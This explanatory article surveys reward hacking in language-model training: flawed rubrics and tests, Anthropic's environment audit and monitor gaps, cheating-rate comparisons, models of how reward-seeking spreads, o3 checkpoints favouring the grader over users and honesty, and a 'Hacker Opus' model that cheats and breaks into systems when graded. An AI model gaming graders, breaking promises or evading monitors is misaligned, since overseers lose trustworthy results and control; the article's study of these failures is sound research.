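Real training runs have produced the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's medical answers before and after training with a strong judge. Leading models chose the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained version on 78.4% when they judged without it. The paper's explanation is that a rubric can reward the points it lists while qualities it omits, such as relevance and conciseness, get worse.

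*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied a model trained on a weighted sum of rubric scores in clinical consultation. The model's coverage of the items listed in the rubric rose by five points, but the appropriateness of its answers fell by 28 points, to less than half the starting level. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that even qualities the rubric covers can conflict. As the total score rose, scores for some qualities fell, because training favoured those with the most criteria.

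A fixed rubric also stops being useful once the model has learned to satisfy it. Late in one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), every answer received full marks in 41.2% of the groups of eight, so the model could learn nothing from the rubric in those groups.

*DR Tulu* (2025), one of the main successors to *Rubrics as Rewards*, changes the rubric during training. It trains a model to research questions and write long answers. A second model reads the current answers and proposes new criteria for each question, based on outside sources. The system keeps a fixed number of criteria, those on which the answers' scores vary most. *RARE* (2026) similarly replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between the answers.

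For the pump manufacturer, such a system might drop the lawsuit criterion once every memo mentioned the lawsuit, and add one about ranking the risks. But choosing criteria by how much scores vary can also discard important ones that no attempt meets, because scores on those don't vary either. A criterion for the saving that every leading model missed in DeepFinance would be one example.

Developers can also combine rubrics with fixed answers when a task has them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which training on both kinds of reward did better than training on either alone.

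### How well model judges agree with experts

The best-known comparison of models with people on professional work is OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. On a subset of 220, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%, according to Kourabi and Patel.

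Comparing whole pieces of work captures qualities that nobody thought to list, but it also rewards appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at accuracy. Each comparison also took an expert more than an hour, which is far too long for the millions of attempts in a large training run.

OpenAI therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures represent less agreement than they seem to, because the measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader matched the experts less well on work by OpenAI's own strongest models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own answers,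 and they still recommend human graders.

Agreement is usually higher on single criteria. Handshake AI, which supplies experts to AI developers, and McGill University created BankerToolBench, a test of investment-banking work. Its model judge agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. But each task has about 150 criteria, so the judge and reviewers would still disagree on about 18 per task. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model judge agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of criteria for open-ended legal tasks. The paper also reports a kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, of 0.589. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement.

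These figures measure only whether the judge applies the criteria as an expert would, so they do not detect the problem with the padded memo, which was that work can meet the criteria without being good.

A model judge can also agree well with experts overall and still miss distinctions they make. *LP-Eval* (2026) had three models grade statements of legal principle. Two gave every statement full marks. The third agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other, but unlike them, it did not rate statements from well-established cases differently from those based on recent ones.

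Experts sometimes disagree for good reasons. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded answers to the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules didn't cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models came close to the majority's reading. A model trained with such a judge would get lower scores for the other defensible reading and learn to treat the majority's as correct.

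### Grading the result or the steps

Halluminate's due-diligence test combines several of these methods, using both fixed checks and AI agents for grading, according to the company's *RL Environments for Financial Services*. The best model averaged 51%. Shao reports that models left out required changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated information. Halluminate sells training environments, so it benefits from a test that models do badly on.

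Hahn and colleagues object that Halluminate studies the steps a model takes but scores only the finished work. Their own rubric also has criteria for whether the model found the relevant evidence and whether that evidence supports its decisions. These criteria catch more errors, but one early mistake can cause the model to fail many later criteria, and the total number of failures then overstates the number of separate errors.

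One of their tasks shows why it helps to grade the steps as well as the final answer. Under the pricing rules, a buyer may count the profits from two new parts only if the chance that both reach production is at least 80%. Both parts need the same approval, which has a 95% chance, and each must pass its own trial, which has a 90% chance. The correct probability is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%. An analyst who counts the shared approval twice gets about 73%. Both figures are below 80%, so both analysts leave the profits out and arrive at the same valuation, and a grader can detect the error only by using a criterion that checks the calculation itself.

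## How graders are gamed and how defects are found

Besides accepting wrong work, a grader can fail correct work, and some tasks have no solution at all. These defects have different effects on training:

| Defect | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts wrong work | The tests cover the reported bug but not the feature that the fix broke | Reinforces bad work |
| The grader rejects right work | A test demands an exact wording that the instruction never gave | Discourages good work, or teaches nothing if every attempt fails |
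| The task is impossible | A file that the model needs is missing | Teaches nothing, unless the model finds a way to cheat |
| The answer is within reach | The project's history contains the fix | Reinforces looking up the answer |

### How common the defects are

Some of the best figures on overly strict tests come from SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 programming tasks based on real bug fixes. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two families of language models, Claude and GPT, examine each condition in the tests. When either family flagged a test as possibly too strict, the models wrote a different fix that followed the bug report and ran the tests on it. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, the tests rejected a fix that the models judged reasonable. Two of the researchers examined 45 of the suspect conditions without knowing the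 models' verdicts. They agreed in only 33 cases that neither the bug report nor the code determined what the condition required, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

One of these tasks is to add a warning that a feature is going out of use. The bug report doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the original developer's exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only on the wording. Training on that group therefore favours guessing or remembering the sentence.

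The tests were also too lenient. On tasks that remained after the audit, 26% of the distinct fixes that passed the tests broke something that had worked before.

Answers that the model can find are harder to count, but they occur in well-known collections. *Avalon-M1 (2026)*, a report on a training run with many environments, found that SWE-Gym exposed the real fix through the project's history. Another collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and a third left reference solutions where the model could read them. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the data company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%.

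### Random grading errors

Suppose a grader makes mistakes at random. It accepts a share a of wrong attempts and rejects a share r of right ones. A right attempt then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a, so the gap between them is

(1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

With a perfect grader the gap is 1. If the grader accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of right ones, the gap shrinks to 0.7.

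Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how this affects GRPO. While the gap is above zero, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero training makes it worse. They confirmed this by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model during training on Python tasks. Its accuracy on new problems rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

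The slowdown is greater on hard tasks. In large groups, the average difference in advantage between right and wrong attempts is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of the attempts are right, the faulty grader in the example reduces this difference from 2.0 to 1.4. If only 2% are right, it reduces the difference from 7.1 to 2.2. At that success rate, 9.8% of all attempts are wrong but accepted, and 1.6% are right and accepted.

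*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and cites measured error rates. In one collection of mathematics problems, over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were right. Model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a certain stock phrase. False acceptances like these are not random, because the model being trained can learn to write the phrase.

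### Why shortcuts are worse than noise

Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly in 2% of its attempts. In another 5%, it takes a shortcut that the grader always accepts. The grader then rewards 7% of the attempts, and five of every seven rewarded attempts are cheats.

The formula for random errors would not reveal the problem. This grader accepts 5 of every 98 wrong attempts and rejects no right ones, so the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong attempts is about 0.95, close to a perfect 1. But the accepted wrong attempts all use the same trick, and training can make that trick more common.

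The same shortcut does much less damage on an easy task:

| Honest successes | Shortcuts | Share of rewarded attempts that are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 2% | 5% | 71% |
| 0% | 5% | 100% |

Developers need hard tasks to keep a strong model learning, and flaws matter most in hard tasks. Shortcuts may also make up a growing share of rewarded attempts during training. In the simplified setting that Rad and colleagues studied, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever rewarded strategy was most common at the start, which on these tasks would be the shortcut.

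A minimum pass rate, which several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, does not screen out impossible tasks that can be passed with a shortcut. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing that way, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 attempts will pass, and the task would look to the developer like a good hard one.

A model has to find a shortcut before training can reinforce it, and some models rarely do. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned very slowly to use the exploits unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits.

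*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests whether models skip a required check, infer the answer from information that happens to be stored near the task, or tamper with the code that computes the score. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found other shortcuts in the successful attempts that the SWE-smith team used for training. One fix handled only the exact case in the test, and another recognised the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. Rajan ran 873 attempts alongside the correct fix, and one model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. The figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5% depending on how two reviewers' verdicts were combined, and no person labelled these cases.

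Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for a model that cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking for methods the designer likely intended raised it to 95%. The rise may be chance, but the request clearly did not solve the problem. In *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a small study of four leading models, agents given an impossible sorting task often cheated even when the prompt prohibited it, and many acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

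### What Anthropic found in its own environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) described how these problems had affected the company's own training. It followed several incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Based partly on an experiment with deliberately flawed training, Anthropic wrote that environments which allow cheating, or which no model can solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

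In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after noticing two habits. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because it had trained in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model from before it learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

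Anthropic had been building tools to catch such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat it had noticed only late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers, programs that flag suspicious behaviour, into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and faults began to accumulate faster than staff could fix or remove them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking.

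In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the software and the review process while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Rewards and environments now had to follow an agreed specification, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before being used in another training run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and reinstated them only after repairs.

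The 10% figure is striking because Anthropic already had an automated review of every environment. But the company did not publish the total number of environments or say how many of the flagged ones rewarded cheating and how many were just broken. The figure also excludes faults that nobody noticed. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

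Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a fault that exposed models' private reasoning to graders in 8% of environments, and argues that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have revealed it. If the samples were spread evenly over the environments, the chance that none came from a faulty environment would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000, though whoever checked them would still have needed to know what to look for.

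### Checking tasks before training

A blind solve by a second expert can show that a task is possible, and it can reveal that the grader is too strict if the grader rejects a correct answer. But one success shows only that the grader accepts one approach. If the expert and the task's writer make the same unstated assumption, neither will notice that the grader depends on it.

Human screening has missed many such faults, even in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of them rejected correct work. That is at least about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set.

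Developers can look for wrong answers that a grader accepts by asking a person or a model to get a high score without doing the work. They then close whatever holes this exposes. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 try this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to three proposed fixes for each. On 22.4% of the tasks, it found a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs, so a grader that withstands one attacker may fail against a newer model.

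Rajan showed the attackers part of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A different fix also isn't always wrong. If only differences on cases described in the bug report count, the rate with part of the fix shown was 21.8%.

Repairs can introduce new defects. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the successful attacks, but the correct fix failed 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result. Adding those tests would have made the grader reject correct work. Another model judged whether the new tests blocked attacks. Rajan could check some of its positive verdicts by running the code, and only about half of those were correct.

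A benchmark can still contain shortcuts after a thorough repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2 (2026)* describes repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in a programming benchmark, which Rajan says took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan then looked for shortcuts in 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found them in 23.

Hidden tests make it harder for a model to write code that satisfies the tests and nothing else. They work only if the model can't find them in the environment. Even then, the model can learn from the reward, over many attempts, what a test requires, as with the exact warning sentence. Adding more hidden tests helps only a little. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 tasks, and these caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes that had previously passed. In two runs, a model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model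 trained without them.

A hidden test is also more likely to depend on something the instruction doesn't mention. The builder can add the missing requirement. In one SWE-Gym task, adding one sentence raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight. But a very detailed instruction can give away the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lists 22 tasks with that defect. Zhang and colleagues attempted 588 repairs, and only 184 passed their checks for leaks and strictness.

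### Monitoring attempts and retiring tasks

Many defects appear only when a capable model starts training. The *Avalon-M1* team audited its environments before the training run but still made 305 fixes to 114 collections of environment code during the run.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two methods for finding cheating in tests of OpenAI's o3. Where scores had no upper limit, METR staff inspected unusually high ones. When they found cheating on a task, they read every attempt at it and found many more cases that the first check had missed, because most failed cheats had not produced a high score. Where scores stopped at 1, they used another model to read the attempts and flag suspicious ones. Both methods produced very many false alarms.

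False alarms are hard to avoid when cheating is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 attempts involve cheating, and that a monitor catches 90 of them but flags 5% of the honest attempts. It will raise 585 alarms, of which only about 15% are real. A reviewer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss a real one, as happened at Anthropic.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the most serious one, because the model's reasoning led them to judge that it was working in a simulation. Using a monitor's verdict as a reward could train the model to avoid detection, so Anthropic modified its monitor for training environments.

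Once a developer finds a faulty task, it can repair or retire it. A common and much cheaper policy is to drop every task that the model never solves. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works as well as an audit. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks and measured its success rate on two programming benchmarks, with three runs for each set:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
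|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Tasks that the model never solved were the most likely to be faulty. In the original set, 74% of them rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. But the never-solved tasks gave GRPO almost nothing to learn from, so they mostly wasted computing power. Dropping them removed only 4% of the groups through which faulty tasks influenced the model. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved did more harm, and their pass rates looked normal.

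The advantage of the audited tasks is modest compared with the variation between runs, but every run on them improved more, averaged over the two benchmarks, than any run on the original tasks. Part of the gain may come from hard tasks that the audit showed to be sound but that a rule based on pass rates would have discarded. The extra tests made no detectable difference, though a real difference could have gone undetected because the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong fixes.

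### How often current models cheat

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public comparison of models that includes a test for reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated at 4.1%. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan does private testing for AI developers but funds its public tests itself.

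With 25 scenarios, the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, however many times Gray Swan ran each scenario. Rates of 50.9% and 62.8% can't come from one or two unusual scenarios, because they require cheating in at least 13 and 16 scenarios, respectively.

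A low cheating rate is weaker evidence about situations outside the test. Suppose one situation in twenty would lead a particular model to cheat. A random selection of 25 situations would include none of these 28% of the time. The results also don't show how a model behaved in training, where it may encounter the same flaw thousands of times.

Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to 0% because agents have many opportunities to cheat in a day's work. If the opportunities were independent, a model with a cheating rate of 0.8% would have about a 15% chance of cheating at least once in 20 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be about 57%.

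*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models (2026)*, an earlier comparison, found a similar spread between developers. It tested leading models in May on programming and other tasks. All of them exploited flawed instructions or scoring, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. The paper also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of exploitation.

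## What training on many graded tasks does to a model's aims

Varied training favours habits that help in many environments over tricks that help in only one. This improves a model's skills, but it might also teach the model the unwelcome habit of working out what the grader will reward, which helps in nearly every environment. This could happen even if none of the environments had faults.

Sorting a list, fixing a calendar program and filing an expense report take different skills, but in all three a model scores higher if it correctly guesses what the grader will check, such as the format of the list, the dates in the hidden tests or the fields in the database. Reward-seeking is a general disposition to work out what the grader will reward and do that, regardless of what the user or developer wants. Reward hacking is narrower and means exploiting a particular flaw. A model can stumble on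 a flaw without any notion of a grader, while a reward-seeker will do the intended work in an environment that rewards only that work.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a reward-seeker and a model that wants what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They behave differently when the grader is flawed, because the reward-seeker then pursues what looks correct, and they may also behave differently when there is no grader. Safety tests may not reveal the difference, since a model that recognises a test can give whatever answers the test rewards.

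### A toy model of how reward-seeking could win

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce reward-seeking. In principle, a model could memorise a good action for every training task without representing reward at all. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a small mathematical model to work out when reward-seeking would still become dominant. It builds on Redwood Research's account, which predicts whether a pattern of thought will prevail from how likely it was before training and how far the behaviour it produces leads to its own reinforcement.

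The toy model works as follows:

1. Divide all attempts into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. In any other attempt, it uses a local skill, a way of doing the task without thinking about reward.
2. For each environment, set the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking and the success rate of each kind of attempt. The difference between the two success rates is the skill gap.
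3. Let training change the probability. If reward-seeking attempts succeed more often than the others, they become more common, much as a fitter variant spreads through a population.
4. Let training improve the skills as well. Each kind of attempt gets better faster when the model makes more attempts of that kind, and each has its own speed of learning, or "learnability". Either can eventually reach perfect success.
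5. Connect the environments. More reward-seeking in one leads to somewhat more in the others, and skills also carry over. Both effects are stronger between similar environments.
6. Continue until nothing changes, then see which kind of attempt dominates.

With one environment, whether reward-seeking takes over depends on how well it and the local skill work at the start and how quickly each improves. Suppose that 1% of attempts are reward-seeking and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest use the local skill and succeed 30% of the time. Reward-seeking starts to spread, but the local skill gets 99% of the practice. If the local skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, the spread stops. Reward-seeking can take over if it starts with a higher success rate and the local skill catches up slowly. It can also take over without that initial advantage if the model learns to do it well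 quickly enough.

Adding environments changes the race because progress in one affects the others. If the environments are all alike and equally connected, together they behave like a single environment where learning gets faster as more are added. The outcome then depends on what transfers best. Learning a better way to sort lists does little for expense reports, but practice in guessing what a checker inspects may help with both. If skill at reward-seeking transfers very well, adding environments always helps reward-seeking, and in most cases adding enough of them lets it win. If the skill transfers about as well as the disposition to seek reward, adding environments helps reward-seeking only when it already has a lead or is very easy to learn.

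The post also calculates how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to win from a given starting probability. With a lead at the start, each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required number of environments by roughly the same factor. For example, if a drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 required five times as many environments, a further drop to 1 in 10,000 would require about 25 times as many as at 1 in 100. A low starting probability therefore offers limited protection if developers keep adding environments.

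The same pattern appeared in simulations with differing environments, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills. The argument depends mostly on those two conditions, which the post assumes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar verbal argument that a widely applicable pattern of thought gets reinforced in more circumstances.

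*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. One is that improving a local skill does nothing for reward-seeking attempts. But a model that has guessed what the hidden tests require still has to write the code, so better programming should help reward-seeking attempts too. The post predicts that accounting for this would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that the toy model gives reward-seeking no disadvantage. If reward-seeking always depends on local skill to do the actual work, training might do better to improve that skill directly. The second was that many skills, such as arithmetic, transfer widely without being reward-seeking. This matters because the toy model has only two kinds of attempt. It can show that variety favours general habits over local ones, but not whether variety favours reward-seeking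 more than careful checking or sound planning, which are also general habits and are what developers hope to get.

There is some evidence that thinking about graders can raise a model's scores. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representations of graders during training lowered its reward. This suggests that the skill gap was real in that model, although the suppression could also have interfered with other abilities.

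### Measuring what makes a trait spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published the paper on 3 December 2026. The framework is meant to describe, in measurable quantities, which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several models and reinforcement learning methods and reports that it held.

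The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Because the total is fixed, each new environment leaves less training for the others. A trick that works in only one environment therefore gets less practice, while a strategy that works in all of them gets as much as before.

Two other papers from November 2026 use ideas from population genetics to calculate how fast a behaviour spreads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this formula for training with GRPO:

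Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Δθ is the gain from one batch in the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how strongly the model favours the behaviour. π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is the average advantage of those attempts, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method.

Suppose that reward-seeking attempts succeed 80% of the time and all others 40%. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, the mean reward is 0.404 and the standard deviation is 0.491, so the average advantage of reward-seeking attempts is (0.8 − 0.404)/0.491, or about 0.81, and the product π · Ā is 0.008. If 10% of attempts are reward-seeking, their average advantage falls to 0.73, but the product rises to 0.073. The push towards reward-seeking is then about nine times as strong because the behaviour is ten times as common. A rare behaviour therefore grows slowly at first even if it succeeds often,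 which gives local skills time to catch up.

The Beam team used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits, such as formulaic layouts and unnecessary formatting. Those habits are visible in the text, but the same method would be harder to apply to reward-seeking, because someone would first have to identify which attempts are reward-seeking.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. For a fixed set of possible answers, the selection part of the equation is

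change in trait level = Cov(s, w)

where s is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, w is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise together. If 20% of answers have a trait and training makes those answers 30% more likely on average, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.3 − 0.2 = 0.06, and the trait's share rises to 26%.

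A trait can spread this way without helping the model succeed, as long as it tends to occur in successful answers. If a model's most careful solutions also happened to mention the grader, training would make such mentions more common. A trait that appears in none of the answers can't spread, however useful it would be. In the paper's experiments with a very small artificial policy, the equation closely matched the changes, as expected, because it is exact when every probability is known. Forecasting a real training run is harder because researchers have to estimate the covariance before training begins.

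### Whether training made o3 follow its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they changed what the model believed its grader wanted and measured how its behaviour changed.

The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that describe what different parties prefer. The documents never show an AI model acting on these preferences, so the trained models can't learn the response by imitation. The researchers could not rely on stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because some models identify such a prompt as a test and side with the user, predicting that the evaluators will reward that.

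Changing beliefs about the grader alone did not work well. If a model learned that the grader liked a certain style of code, it might conclude that users liked it too and adopt the style to please them. The team therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. For a behaviour f, the measure is

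gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

where R is the rate at which the model shows f. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, so that a rate already near 0 or 100% could still register a large change.

They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

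They then tested the o3 checkpoints on 14 sets of coding tasks, using three style choices that have no right answer. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between those two changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, because that should have widened all the gaps.

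Another test concerned honesty. The model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the earlier checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the later one. When the later checkpoint believed that honesty would be rewarded, it broke the promise only 9% of the time, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. When it believed that completion would be rewarded, it broke the promise 87% of the time. Its rate before reading any documents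 was already close to 87%, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

Measuring how often the model discussed graders in its written reasoning would have revealed little of this change. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of attempts.

Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86. This suggests that learning to exploit particular flaws can strengthen a model's general concern with what graders reward.

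These results show that reward-seeking increased during one training run, but they don't test the prediction about variety. The run included no comparison of narrow and broad sets of environments, and later checkpoints had received more training of every kind. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, keeping the total number of attempts the same.

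The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, so it is modest evidence. The toy model allows for such a result, since a lower starting probability or less varied training can leave local skills ahead.

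### Whether misconduct stays within graded tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested models mainly on programming, where signs of a grader are common. In an experiment published in August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic looked at whether bad habits from training also appear elsewhere. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the most easily cheated environments they could find and called the result Hacker Opus.

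Hacker Opus cheated in many kinds of graded task and was willing to break into other computer systems in a simulation to get a better score. On requests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary Opus model. It refused to help with serious violence or to escape its developers' control when someone urged it to. But researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible in its environment.

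This differs from an earlier result known as emergent misalignment. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the prompt gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker Opus may have treated cheating as an accepted part of graded tasks and so had no reason to change its behavior elsewhere.

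The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes another explanation. Quick habits, such as a sensational writing style, carry over from graded tasks to everyday use, while multi-step plans, such as breaking into a website to get an answer, appear only where they serve the model's goal. This fits nostalgebraist's everyday experience with two models that many people had caught cheating on benchmarks, but one user's experience can't show how often rare misconduct occurs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead thinks the difference depends on the type of grader. A model can hack an automatic checker, but it can only flatter or mislead a grader who applies a rubric. People are more like rubric graders, so a model may flatter or mislead them too, which is harder to notice than hacking. If Schulman is right, the growing use of rubrics could make habits learned on graded tasks more likely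 to appear in ordinary conversation.

Hacker Opus behaved well on ordinary requests, which is reassuring, but in practice the line between ordinary requests and graded tasks may not hold. A programming agent regularly works with test suites, which look much like the graders used in its training. Someone seeking forbidden help might also claim that a request was part of a graded test. As models do longer tasks with more automatic checks, more of their real work will resemble the conditions under which Hacker Opus misbehaved.

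### Training on good conduct

The same generalisation could help developers if they reward the right behaviour. In June 2026, OpenAI published a study of reinforcement learning on realistic conversations in health, education, science, law and other fields, which rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness, willingness to accept correction and concern for people's well-being. OpenAI mixed a small share of these conversations into a model's usual training and compared it with a model trained with the same amount of computing power.

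A model that OpenAI researchers gave a small amount of "beneficial trait" training improved on 44 of 53 tests of conduct, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The tests covered subjects including deception, flattery, reward hacking and mental health. Training on health conversations alone improved scores on tests of deception and reward hacking, and training without health or science data improved scores on health tests. The model also resisted hostile prompts and later harmful training better than the comparison model.

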